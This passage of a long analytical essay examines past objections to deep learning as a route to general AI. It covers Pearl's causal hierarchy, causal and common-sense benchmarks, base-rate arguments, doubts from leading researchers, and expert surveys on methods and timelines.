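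- **Doing.** What happens if we act? P(*y* | do(*x*)) is the probability of *y* if we step in and make *x* happen.
- **Imagining.** What would have happened otherwise? P(*y*ₓ | *x*′, *y*′) is the probability that *y* would have happened under *x*, given that *x*′ and *y*′ are what actually happened.

In general, one cannot answer questions at a higher level using only data from a lower one. Suppose a barometer's needle is low on half of all days, and storms occur on exactly those days. In the records, P(storm | low) = 1. If low needles cause storms, pushing the needle down by hand will always bring a storm, so P(storm | do(low)) = 1. But if falling air pressure causes both, pushing the needle will not affect the weather, so P(storm | do(low)) = 0.5. Both explanations fit the records perfectly, so more records of the same kind would not show which is correct.

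Experiments can also fail to show what would have happened to a particular person under a different treatment. Suppose half the patients who take a drug in a trial recover, and so do half of those who don't take it. The results would be the same whether the drug had no effect on anyone or cured half the patients and stopped the other half from recovering. Joe, who took the drug and recovered, would have recovered without it in the first case but not in the second.

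Assumptions can fill the gap. If we know that *z* is the only thing that influences both *x* and *y*, and that *y* does not influence *x*, we can compare cases with the same *z* and average over how common each value of *z* is:

P(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ P(*y* | *x*, *z*) · P(*z*), summing over the values of *z*.

Pearl thought deep learning was excellent for estimating the probabilities on the right-hand side of the formula. But somebody has to know that the formula is correct, and they can't learn that from the records alone. The mathematics has held up. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a 2022 proof by Bareinboim and colleagues that, for almost all causal models, observation doesn't determine the higher levels of the causal hierarchy.

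Pearl concluded that human-level AI "cannot emerge solely from model-blind learning machines". His argument also required the premise that learning machines only receive data from the level of seeing, which was doubtful even in 2018. DeepMind's Atari system moved a joystick and received the consequences, so it had data from the level of doing. Pearl himself wrote that children learn the effects of actions by playing with things. Text also contains more than observations, because people write down what happened in their experiments and explain why. A network trained on text that includes an explanation of barometers has the information it needs to choose between the two theories about storms.

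*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) reports that systems can learn strategies for experimenting from purely passive training and then use them when they can act, particularly if the training includes explanations in words. The paper adds that learning by acting can still be much more effective.

By 2026 the best models could answer most clearly stated causal questions. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested models in simulated worlds with hidden causes, where they could request observations or run experiments before answering. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 made no mistakes on 50 questions that stated exactly what to find out.

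In a harder test, Chen and colleagues told a model only that the output of a system such as a greenhouse or a data centre had dropped. The model had 15 experiments to find which of about 25 controls to adjust, and it had to explain the cause as well as recommend a fix. The researchers assigned the controls' roles at random, so general knowledge about greenhouses was of little use. GPT-6 Astra did best, succeeding in 43% of the worlds, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol with 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 17%. When two independent causes each accounted for part of the loss, Astra found a working fix only 6% of the time and Sol never did. Models that tested a working fix nearly always recommended it, so most of the difficulty was in deciding what to test. The study compared the models with each other and with scripted procedures, but not with human engineers.

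*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) used 40 cases from research on the effects of real policies, and concluded that language models can draw on causal knowledge but fail when they have to override an intuitive expectation.

The evidence on imagining is weaker. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) asked six models 220 open-ended questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 64.62 out of 100. But another language model graded the answers, and half of the score depended on whether the answer spelled out each causal step, so a brief answer could lose marks even if the reasoning behind it was sound. The strongest models of late 2026 are also newer than any of the six.

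Pearl's theorem is still correct, but systems that learned largely by prediction have nevertheless answered questions about actions. They are bad at choosing an informative experiment when nobody has said what the question is, a skill closer to scientific judgement.

### Common sense and rare situations

In 2015, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis opened a review of common-sense reasoning with questions that people answer instantly. They asked whether Prince William is taller than his baby son, whether a polyester shirt would do as a salad ingredient, and whether pushing a pin into a carrot leaves the hole in the vegetable or in the pin. Answering them means combining knowledge from very different sources, and no one would think to put such questions in a training set. Marcus wrote in 2018 that, as far as he knew, nobody had tried to tackle them with deep learning, but current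 chatbots answer all three easily.

Melanie Mitchell, another computer scientist, argued in 2019 that the real world contains an enormous number of improbable situations. AI Impacts listed this as the problem of long tails. If there were 10,000 kinds of strange event on the roads, and each occurred on one journey in a million, about 1% of journeys would include a strange event. But training data from 100,000 journeys would include only about a tenth of the kinds. People also meet strange events for the first time and get by on common sense, so the objection is only as strong as the case that machines lack common sense.

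Marcus pressed the point in a March 2020 public debate with Danny Lange, head of AI at the software company Unity. In MIT Technology Review's *A debate between AI experts shows a battle over the technology's future* (2020), he describes a system that identified a baseball with foam on it as an espresso. He said somebody could add foamy baseballs to the training data, but there would always be cases nobody had thought of. Lange answered that most such failures came from weak models trained on only 10 or 20 million images, and that much larger and more varied data, some of it simulated, would fix them. Lange's answer was a forecast, and most of the examples that existed in 2020 supported Marcus.

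*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is a good test of who was right. The researchers, all at Google, wrote questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if at least one of several recent models got it wrong at least once and at least three out of four people got it right. Each question comes with three slightly altered versions, making 136 families of four. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times.

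On a single try, the five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly. The researchers also estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of the four versions in a family four times. The estimate was 92.4% of families for GPT-6.2 Astra and averaged 85.8% for the top five. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind Astra on a single try but 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure.

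People were not fully reliable on these questions either, as a single person answered those in the final set correctly 90.8% of the time. If that rate held for the altered versions, and mistakes were independent, one person with one try at each question would get a whole family of four right about 68% of the time (0.908⁴). This estimate is rough because nobody gave people the altered versions, but it suggests that Astra is at least as dependable on these questions as the average participant, even though the researchers had selected them for being hard for models and easy for people.

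The mistakes give the critics more support. In one family of questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version. That version drew 78 wrong answers out of 108, while the other three together drew 11, although people had checked that the logic was the same in all four. This closely resembles the Breakout system that could not cope with a raised paddle. In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model had accepted a false premise or solved the well-known form of a puzzle and ignored a changed detail. These are the type of errors Marcus had warned about, in which networks do well near their training examples and fail further from them.

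However, he nearly reversed deep learning's strengths and weaknesses. In 2018 he thought that deep learning was naturally suited to perception and that inference needed other tools. Kelly and colleagues traced 73% of the models' wrong answers to visual mistakes, mainly miscounting objects or misjudging a position or direction. The models almost always solved the logical deduction problems, which people found hardest. *HumanSightBench* (2026), with 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also reports consistent weaknesses in models' vision.

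### Which objections held up

The answer depends on how strongly one states each objection, so the table gives some of them in more than one form.

| Objection | How it stands in late 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No neural network can combine known parts systematically | Refuted | Lake and Baroni's 2023 network |
| Ordinary training will not reliably produce this ability | Partly borne out | Large drops on unseen visual combinations |
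| Every new task needs a large training set | Refuted | Zhou and colleagues' 14 examples |
| Networks need far more data than people do | Borne out | The size of the text collections behind language models |
| Small changes to a task cause failures | Partly borne out | Altered questions in *Humanity's First Exam* |
| Systems that learn by prediction can't answer questions about actions | Refuted for clearly stated questions | Chen and colleagues' 50 questions |
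| They can't investigate causes for themselves | Partly borne out | At most 43% success with 15 experiments |
| Deep learning has little to offer on common sense | Refuted | Everyday questions that models now answer |
| Neural networks can't follow abstract rules or handle nested structure | Met, but perhaps only by new methods | Step-by-step working |

The last row is the most contested. Marcus complained that networks treated a sentence as a flat string of words, ignoring its nested structure, and that they picked up statistical patterns instead of rules. Models have largely overcome these weaknesses, but much of the improvement comes from working through a problem in writing before answering. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Gemini 4 Carbon passed the strict test on 97.5% of the mathematical and rule-based families when it could reason at length, and on 55.1% when it reasoned only a little.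 On the visual families, the difference was just three points. Zhou and colleagues' model also depended on breaking down SCAN's commands step by step, and it wrote its working in Python notation.

Marcus had called for hybrids of deep learning and symbolic AI, and he could fairly say that a network writing out steps in words or code is manipulating symbols. But the same trained network produces those steps. Kelly and colleagues gave the models no calculator, search engine or way to run code, so no separate symbolic program was doing the reasoning. The 2023 experiment is also hard to classify. It used an ordinary transformer but a special kind of training, and Lake and Baroni had proposed training of that general kind as one of their remedies in 2017. Someone who had said in 2018 that deep learning needed a new idea could count either the written steps or the special training as that idea.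 Whether either counts as scaling is a separate question.

AI Impacts left several of Marcus's ten limits off its list, including his complaint that nobody could tell from a network's millions of weights why it gave a particular answer. Marcus was unsure how much this would matter in the long run. AI Impacts was interested only in whether machines could perform as well as people. A machine can do that without anyone understanding it, so nothing in the table counts against this complaint. It is also the one MIRI's defenders rely on when they say the organisation's real objection to neural networks was about safety.

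## Doubts drawn from AI's history and from deep learning's own researchers

Someone who had never heard of SCAN or Frostbite could still doubt deep learning by taking the outside view, which means judging a case by how similar past cases turned out, without examining its details. AI has a long record of confident predictions that failed, and several well-known people thought this was reason enough to expect general AI to be far off. Some of the people who built neural networks professionally also had doubts. Their doubts are especially good evidence for the shared-doubt explanation, because they knew the technology well and had little to gain from criticizing it.

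### Arguments from the record

The philosopher David Chalmers pointed out in *The Singularity* (2010) that people who pioneer a method of building AI tend to predict great things for it, and that disappointment follows. This had happened with hand-written programs, machine learning and artificial evolution, in which researchers breed programs by variation and selection. Many of the predictions were not obviously unreasonable at the time, so Chalmers thought their failure should change our expectations a good deal, though he wasn't sure exactly how.

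He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, although he would have been surprised to see it within three decades. He doubted that anyone would get there by writing the program directly, but he did not rule out machine learning. He thought the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms, and that nobody had come close. That judgement now looks wrong, since the basic design behind AlexNet already existed in 2010 and mostly lacked data and fast chips.

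MIRI knew this argument. Chalmers became interested in writing about the subject when he was invited to the 2009 Singularity Summit, run by the organisation that became MIRI, and he thanked Michael Vassar, then its president, for comments. Yudkowsky had also used a version of the argument in 2008, when he mocked neural networks for their age and so judged them by their record. The outside view may therefore have been one of his reasons, and not just a justification his defenders found later.

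In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here*, Brooks (2018), a roboticist who taught at MIT and co-founded iRobot, suspected that human-level AI was harder than detecting gravitational waves, controlling nuclear fusion or developing chemistry, and would take hundreds of years. Physicists first detected gravitational waves 99 years after Einstein predicted them in 1916, although Rainer Weiss had sketched the successful method in 1967, when the lasers and computers it needed were already on sale. For more than sixty years, people had been predicting that controlled nuclear fusion was forty years away. Chemistry took millennia to develop, even though people had the incentive of turning lead into gold.

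However, he chose slow examples. Physicists had a working nuclear reactor in 1942, four years after the discovery of fission. Even the slow cases are poor guides to when success will come. By 2014 physicists had gone 98 years without detecting gravitational waves, and they detected them the next year.

Brooks's companion essay, *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today*, discusses seven capabilities that AI could hardly manage in 2018. AI Impacts cited it to support an argument from lack of progress, which held that researchers had still not solved tasks they had set themselves several decades earlier, such as handling objects with a robot arm and answering open-ended questions. This was a fair description of the field in 2018, although chatbots now answer open-ended questions routinely.

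Some of what Brooks wrote about neural networks was already out of date. He thought the symbols they produce appear only as outputs, with no way to feed them back in. But translation networks, including the transformer of 2017, already produced sentences one word at a time, taking in each word before choosing the next. Brooks was also confident that whatever made his predictions look dated would be something most researchers had not yet heard of, and certainly not a hot topic of 2018. It turned out to be deep learning, the hottest topic of all, using a design that Google researchers had published thirteen months before his essay.

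AI Impacts also cited Michael Jordan, a leading machine learning researcher at Berkeley, on the lack of progress. Synced's *Michael I. Jordan Interview* (2018) summarises the essay he published that spring, *Artificial Intelligence — The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*. His main complaint, though, was that people used "AI" for three different goals: imitating human intelligence, building tools that extend it (such as search engines), and building infrastructure that uses data to run things like transport or medicine. He thought imitating people was a worthy but very distant goal, and a bad main strategy for reaching the other two. Most of this is about priorities, and someone could agree with it and still believe that deep learning would eventually produce AGI.

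### A worked base rate

None of these writers turned the record into a number, but it is easy to do. Suppose that four approaches to general AI have failed and someone proposes another. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for cases like this, known as the rule of succession. If there have been *s* successes in *n* attempts, and we had no idea of the success rate beforehand, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is

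(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

With no successes in four attempts, the answer is 1/6, or about 17%.

"No idea" here means that we start by treating every success rate *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The chance of four failures in a row is (1 − *p*)⁴, so four failures make high values of *p* much less believable than low ones. The chance of success next time is the average of *p*, weighted by how believable each value now is:

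∫ *p*(1 − *p*)⁴ d*p* ÷ ∫ (1 − *p*)⁴ d*p* = (1/30) ÷ (1/5) = 1/6,

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. An easier way to remember the rule is to pretend that we had already seen one success and one failure before the real attempts began.

The arithmetic is sound, but it is hard to say what counts as an attempt. Brooks listed four main approaches to AI: symbolic AI, neural networks, traditional robotics and behaviour-based robotics, which he invented and in which many simple reactions to the surroundings run side by side. He thought none of them was close to human-level intelligence, alone or in combination. But we can't count deep learning as one of the four failures if it is the approach we want to assess. On the other hand, Brooks noted that researchers had already abandoned neural networks three times, and each abandonment could count as a failure too.

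| What we count as failures | Number | Chance for the next attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Brooks's other three approaches | 3 | 1 in 5 |
| Any four earlier approaches | 4 | 1 in 6 |
| Brooks's other three, plus three abandoned rounds of neural networks | 6 | 1 in 8 |

The starting assumption affects the estimate more than the number of failed approaches does. Treating every success rate as equally likely gives the first approach a 50% chance, which is generous for something as hard as general AI. Someone who instead starts at 10% can represent that as one imagined success and nine imagined failures. Four actual failures would then lower the estimate to 1 in 14, about 7%.

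The rule also wrongly treats the attempts as interchangeable. In the 1980s researchers could train networks of only two or three layers. By 2018 they had far more computing power and data, and a string of successes.

We can use odds to account for deep learning's successes. A chance of 1 in 6 is odds of 1 to 5. Suppose the results up to AlphaGo were three times as likely if deep learning would lead to AGI as if it would not. The odds then become 3 to 5, and the chance rises to 38%. The factor of three is invented. A factor of 1.5 would give 23%, and a factor of 10 would give 67%. The factor also lets us state the framing explanation precisely. Someone who believed that neural networks only avoid the real problem would use a factor close to one, so AlphaGo would barely change their mind.

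The record therefore supports doubt, since most reasonable ways of counting make deep learning more likely to fail than to succeed, before considering its results. But even a one in six chance, the same as rolling a six with a single die, is too high to dismiss. The same reasoning applies to any rival approach, including the more transparent kind of AI that MIRI hoped to find. That approach had no successes to raise its odds, and MIRI itself expected its effort to fail.

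### What deep learning's own researchers doubted

The most quoted doubt came from Geoffrey Hinton, who told the news site Axios in September 2017 that he was "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation. Nearly all deep learning depends on this method, which computes how each weight affects a network's error. According to the Axios report, as quoted in Slashdot's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Says We Need To Start Over* (2017), Hinton said "throw it all away and start again" and thought big advances would probably need entirely new methods.

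Others quickly made use of this. In a tweet that The Next Web (2018) reproduced, Marcus said Hinton had confirmed what Marcus had been saying for two decades. Marcus also opened his paper on deep learning's limits with another line from the interview. Two weeks after the interview, MIT Technology Review (2017) wrote that almost every AI advance its readers had heard of depended on a breakthrough three decades old.

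Hinton later told the writer Martin Ford, in the 2018 interview book *Architects of Intelligence*, that the report had left out the context. He said he had been talking about how the brain works. The brain might not use backpropagation, and if it doesn't, whatever it does use would be worth trying in machines. He had never meant that people should stop using backpropagation, which "would be crazy". This explanation doesn't perfectly fit the Axios report, in which he called for new methods in AI and not just in neuroscience, but it is consistent with everything else he told Ford. He expected AI to work through large networks of artificial neurons, and he compared people who wanted to combine deep learning with symbolic AI to a car maker who admits that electric motors are good and then uses one to inject petrol into the engine.

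Hinton did have doubts about timing. Ford asked him when a machine might hold a two-hour conversation as well as a person. Hinton thought there was a reasonable chance of this in somewhere between 10 and 100 years, and a very small chance before the end of the next decade. He expected reasoning to be one of the last things neural networks would do well. A safety researcher who thought in 2018 that AGI from neural networks was decades away was therefore no more sceptical than deep learning's most famous advocate. Hinton's views did not, however, support the stronger claim that neural networks were the wrong approach altogether.

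François Chollet came closer to that position. He worked at Google and had written Keras, a popular software library for building neural networks. In *The limitations of deep learning*, a May 2017 post on the Keras blog, he argued that a deep network is only a chain of smooth geometric transformations. He compared the process to uncrumpling a ball of paper, where each layer is one movement of the hands. He wrote that a network can learn to connect inputs to outputs if its examples are packed closely enough together, but that it can't learn most computer programs because they are not smooth transformations. He thought more layers and more data would help only superficially.

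Chollet called what networks do "local generalization" because they cope only with inputs close to their training examples. He credited people with "extreme generalization", which lets them work out the physics and land a rocket on the moon after one or a few attempts, where a network would need thousands or millions of practice launches. He also predicted that nobody could train a deep learning model to read a product description and write the program, even with millions of descriptions paired with finished code. Models now routinely write programs from descriptions. By December 2017, Chollet thought that deep learning had reached diminishing returns on most of the problems it had transformed, such as vision and speech, according to a remark Marcus quoted.

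Even so, he wanted to build on deep learning. In *The future of deep learning*, published the same month as the first post, he proposed systems that would combine neural networks with ordinary programming tools such as loops and lists, and would learn how to assemble the parts for each new task. He thought such a system could be called an AGI. He regarded AlphaGo as an early example of this combination, because expert programmers had designed its search by hand and only certain parts had learned from data. He therefore saw AlphaGo as weak evidence for scaling. He had no theory about safety to defend, and in the same post he dismissed the idea of a robot apocalypse as pure fantasy.

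Alex Irpan complained that deep reinforcement learning was unreliable. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, Irpan (2018) wrote that when people asked him whether reinforcement learning could solve their problem, he told them it couldn't, and he thought he was right at least 70% of the time. Such systems learned slowly and often controlled simulated robots less well than older methods that needed no training. But the "Yet" in his title mattered to him. He worked on deep reinforcement learning because he believed it could succeed, although he thought some of the obstacles were fundamentally difficult. Two years later, Tessler replied in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that researchers had tackled most of the problems on Irpan's list.

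Demis Hassabis and three colleagues thought that neuroscience could supply some of what deep learning lacked. In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), they credited the study of the brain with several ideas that deep learning already used, including the Atari system's replay of past experience. They hoped it would also help with learning from few examples, carrying knowledge over to new tasks and planning by imagining what might happen. They meant to build these abilities into neural networks, and Hassabis then ran a company that aimed to build AGI. The paper is evidence that informed people thought deep learning needed more ideas, but not that they thought it was a dead end.

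Ali Rahimi, another Google researcher, said while accepting an award at a leading machine learning conference in December 2017 that the field had become a kind of alchemy. He granted that alchemy had produced useful things, but he worried that researchers relied on methods they couldn't explain, even as society began to depend on the results. Of all these complaints, his is the closest to MIRI's, because it is about researchers' understanding of their methods rather than what the systems could do.

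Yann LeCun, who by then led AI research at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he pointed out that inventions usually come before the theory that explains them. People built steam engines before they had worked out thermodynamics, and aeroplanes before they had a theory of flight. This is almost the opposite of Yudkowsky's view that you need a concept of lift before you can build a flying machine.

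LeCun went on to blame the demand for theory for the neglect of neural networks. He said the field had dropped them for more than ten years, despite ample evidence that they worked, because nobody could prove that their training would settle on a good answer. Hinton similarly told Ford that reviewers rejected LeCun's papers on computer vision, even when his system beat the best alternatives, because they thought it was the wrong way to do vision. If this is right, some of the expert doubt that safety researchers could have pointed to was itself a product of framing, because the experts discounted results from methods that didn't fit their theory of what a respectable method looks like.

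LeCun and Hinton were on the losing side for years, which may affect how they tell the story. Hinton acknowledged that in the early 1990s support vector machines recognised handwritten digits better than neural networks and needed less fiddling. AI as Normal Technology's *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* mentions the view that low interest in neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s was a prudent response to the evidence. It also warns that having proved sceptics wrong before does not guarantee doing so again, which is a fair use of the outside view against deep learning's supporters. Both accounts could be true of different years, since it was reasonable to prefer the support vector machine in 1993 but unreasonable to reject a vision system that beat its rivals.

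### Who still expects a new approach

Hinton no longer expects a long wait. In June 2026 he warned that people are creating beings that will soon be much smarter than us, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*. Chollet has changed his mind less. In a later edition of his textbook, the chapter *The future of AI* has a section headed "Scale isn't all you need".

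LeCun, who fiercely defended neural networks in 2017, has become the best-known sceptic about large language models. He thinks that making them bigger will never produce human-level intelligence. In November 2025 he announced that he was leaving Meta to start a company that works on "world models", systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, is a more surprising doubter, because people who believe in scaling often cite his essay arguing that attempts to build human knowledge into AI hold back progress. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models were a dead end. He said they learn to imitate what people write, when they should learn continually from the consequences of their own actions.

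Two months later Ilya Sutskever, who helped create AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, told Patel that an age of scaling was giving way to a new age of research. He argued that current models generalise much worse than people and that more computing power alone would not fix this. He expected it would take 5 to 20 years to build a system that could learn as well as a person. Sutton and Sutskever both spoke before any of the 2026 models came out.

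All three want to replace or add to the way developers train today's language models, and expect to do it with neural networks. Brooks would have counted their proposals as the same approach.

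## What surveys and interviews found about experts' views

Hinton, Chollet and Brooks were famous enough for journalists to quote, so their doubts are a poorer guide than surveys to what most researchers thought. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, counted eleven surveys about human-level AI between 2006 and their own in 2018. The best known were mainly about when it would arrive. Two of them also included a question about which methods would lead to it, but not about whether deep learning would be enough. The claim that most experts doubted deep learning would be enough before 2019 is therefore partly a guess.

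### Polls that asked about methods

*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reported the views of 21 people at AGI-09, a March 2009 conference in Washington for people trying to build general AI. All but four were doing AI research, and six were PhD students. One question was about what kind of design the first AGIs would use. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* lists the options as neural networks, probability theory, mathematical theory, logic that allows for uncertainty, artificial evolution, nonlinear dynamical systems, a big store of facts entered by hand, and an "integrative" design combining several of these. A strong majority preferred an integrative design. No single technique had strong support from more than a few people, and the most popular was probability theory.

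When respondents considered what would happen if somebody spent $100 billion a year on AGI (or $1 billion, because of a typing error on some forms), their predicted dates for AGI moved by only a few years. Many thought that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable people, and several thought a flood of money would slow things down. This view is nearly the opposite of a belief in scaling, since computing power is one of the main things that money can buy. MIRI saw its own work in a similar way, so in 2009 at least some other people with a special interest in AGI shared its faith in theory. But 21 people at one small conference can't represent the field, and nobody knows how many others declined to take part. AI Impacts also warned that people who attend such a conference probably expect human-level AI sooner than most do.

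Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed a larger group. Between November 2012 and May 2013 they invited 549 people, and 170 replied (31%). They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They asked respondents to pick the "research approaches that might contribute the most" to HLMI from a list of 17, and allowed more than one choice.

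| Option | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures (designs that join up memory, planning and so on) | 42.0% |
| Algorithms taken from the study of the brain | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computers | 37.3% |
| Large collections of data | 35.5% |
| Methods that nobody knows yet | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation (copying a brain in software) | 29.0% |
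| Systems based on logic | 21.3% |
| Algorithmic complexity theory | 20.7% |
| None (no method will ever contribute) | 17.8% |
| Bayesian nets | 2.6% |

Neural networks came fourth of the 17 options in the table, with nearly twice as many votes as logic-based systems. The 60% of experts who didn't tick neural networks didn't necessarily think little of them. By that reasoning, 52% thought little of cognitive science, which came top, and 79% thought little of logic. The percentages for all 17 options add up to about 474%, so the average person ticked nearly five boxes, and a tick meant only that an approach belonged on a fairly long shortlist.

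Large language models were later built by combining neural networks, fast hardware and a great deal of data. More than a third of the respondents chose each of these, but the published percentages don't show how many chose all three. That share could be anywhere from zero to 35.5%, and even people who chose all three might have thought that other things were necessary too.

Some people seem to have answered carelessly. About 30 ticked "no method will ever contribute", yet only seven said that the probability of HLMI would never reach 50%. Many of the 30 therefore contradicted themselves, unless they skipped the question about dates. Bayesian nets, a well-known technique based on probability theory, came last, although probability theory had been the most popular single technique at AGI-09 four years earlier. This probably reflects the wording of the list more than a sharp fall in the reputation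 of probability theory. Müller and Bostrom themselves called the particular options "not of much significance", and they put the question first partly to make people think about what HLMI would involve before giving dates.

The sample has problems too. Of the 170 replies, 72 came from people at two Oxford conferences on general AI and 43 from a conference on the philosophy of AI in Thessaloniki. The people who ran the survey had organised or hosted all three events. Only 29 replies came from the 100 most cited authors in AI, and the other 26 came from the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which had about 250 members. However, the groups differed little in which approaches they chose, except that 46% of the general AI group chose whole brain emulation and none of the most cited authors did.

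The poll began just after AlexNet won the ImageNet contest and ended before the Atari result came out. Even so, a safety researcher who followed the poll would have ranked neural networks above algorithmic complexity theory, the option closest to MIRI's mathematics of idealised reasoning. MIRI's defenders would reply that MIRI chose its research for safety, and the poll was only about what would work.

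### Why a date says little about method

The largest survey of the period has nothing comparable. In 2016 Katja Grace and four colleagues contacted 1,634 people who had published at the two leading machine learning conferences the year before, and 352 (about 21%) replied. In this survey, which AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) describes in detail, HLMI meant that unaided machines could do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The combined forecast was a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years. Some respondents were confident it would arrive within a decade, while others saw only a 10% chance by the end of the century.

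The answers also depended on how Grace and her colleagues asked the question. People asked when there would be a 50% chance of HLMI gave a median answer of 40 years. Others, asked how likely it was to exist in 40 years, gave a median of 30%. Another group first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver, and then estimated when machines could do every job. Their median for a 50% chance was 90 years. This is inconsistent with the 40-year median for HLMI, because machines that can do every task can do every job.

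Suppose, though, that we take the 45 years at face value. The forecast is a sum:

P(HLMI by 2061) = P(HLMI by 2061 through deep learning) + P(HLMI by 2061 some other way).

A 50% chance of general AI by a given date could be 45% through deep learning and 5% through other methods, or the reverse. Someone who is sure that deep learning will lead to general AI, but slowly, can therefore give the same date as someone who thinks it never will. Müller and Bostrom looked for a connection between the approaches people favoured and the dates they gave, and found none worth reporting.

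The median respondent in 2016 who named years put a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence at 15 years away, and so could not consistently have given deep learning more than a 10% chance of producing it by then. The survey is therefore good evidence that machine learning researchers doubted deep learning would produce general AI soon, but it doesn't show whether they thought it eventually would.

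Experts had even stronger doubts about timing when Yudkowsky was writing his early posts. At AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 123 people answered a question about when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom, who obtained the unpublished results, report that 41% said more than 50 years and another 41% said never. The organisers also asked how soon people would understand the brain's "mental steps" well enough to make a machine simulate human thought. They evidently assumed that understanding would come first, much as DirectedEvolution found Yudkowsky had in his posts. That assumption is a natural one to make when asking about simulating the human mind, so the question is only a hint that mainstream researchers shared it with him.

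The questions in the 2016 survey that came closest to the subject of scaling were about past progress. Groups of between 59 and 71 people estimated how much less progress AI would have made over the previous decade if one input had been reduced. The median answer was 30% less with half the research effort, 40% less with half the funding or half the effort on training data, and 50% less with half as much progress in algorithms. The median was also 50% less if the price of computing had fallen by a factor of 5 instead of 20.

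That is a lot of credit for hardware. Measured in halvings of the price, a fivefold fall is about 54% of a twentyfold one (log 5 ÷ log 20), so someone who thought progress depended only on those halvings would have answered 46%. The medians add up to 210%, so they can't be shares of a fixed total. Presumably the ingredients overlap, since funding pays for researchers and computers. Still, these researchers thought cheaper computing had mattered about as much as new ideas. They could consistently believe both that it had driven a decade of progress and that it would never be enough to reach general AI.

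Gruetzemacher and colleagues did not ask about method either. They approached people at random at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 and collected 406 email addresses, and 164 people (40.4%) completed the survey. The median estimate was 50 years until there would be an even chance of a broadly capable system that could do 99% of the tasks people are paid for. The most relevant question was how much faster AI would advance if every researcher had unlimited computing power, and 51.2% expected the pace to at least double. This shows that they thought limited computing power was slowing AI down, but not how far they thought AI would get with more.

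### Why experts disagreed, 2019 to 2020

The reasons are clearer in a set of interviews. In 2019 and early 2020, a researcher interviewed 25 experts for 30 to 60 minutes each about what might prevent deep learning from leading to HLMI. Here HLMI meant algorithms that together match average adults in the mental skills needed for economically useful work. Fifteen of the experts worked in machine learning or other areas of computer science. The others included philosophers, psychologists, mathematicians and neuroscientists.

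Between them they named 40 limitations, many of which resemble the objections that Marcus and others had already published. More usefully, the researcher looked for places where optimists and pessimists were appealing to the same unsettled issue, and found five:

- whether neural networks form abstract concepts
- whether their success on unfamiliar test data is a reason for optimism
- whether they can build causal explanations of the world, and whether they need to
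- whether an ability to plan would emerge if a network learned in a complicated enough environment
- whether a system has to learn by acting in the real world

These disagreements stemmed from a more general one about whether greater scale would be enough or new insights were needed. The optimists were impressed by what larger amounts of data and computing had already achieved, and thought that new skills such as reasoning might appear as networks grew. Some found it plausible that researchers already had all the basic ideas and could reach HLMI by trial and error, without understanding deep learning much better. One was certain that existing techniques would work with as much computation as evolution had used, which is a very large amount.

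The pessimists thought that essential ideas were missing. They saw past successes as weak evidence because researchers might already have picked the easy applications. But they often dismissed scaling as impractical or inefficient rather than impossible. Someone who thought in 2019 that a big enough network might work, but that nobody would ever pay for one, was making a prediction about budgets as much as about intelligence. That prediction could turn out wrong even if their opinion of neural networks stayed the same.

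Nobody in either camp thought deep learning was useless, and few took a definite position. Most disagreed about how likely each possibility was. One of the more optimistic interviewees complained that anyone who gave HLMI only a 0.1% chance within ten years had to be more than 99% sure that many reasonable views of the world were wrong.

We can't infer from the interviews which camp was larger, because the researcher chose people for the variety of their arguments, preferred those who already knew about HLMI, and found most of them in London, Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area. The interviews were also about the limits of deep learning, so they were likely to produce a long list of limits. They took place around or after GPT-2's release, which makes it more striking that well-informed people still disagreed about whether scale would be enough.

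### Later surveys that asked about scaling

In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with language, about scale. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) reports the answers of 327 people who had each published at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. They were roughly 5% of the 6,300 or so people who met that standard.

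Two years after GPT-3 came out, only 17% of those who took a side agreed that scaled-up versions of established techniques, with the computing and data that could exist this century, would be enough to "practically solve any important real-world problem or application in NLP". About half thought that solving some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure (50%) or strong assumptions built in by experts (51%). Supporters of symbolic AI had been recommending ingredients like these for years.

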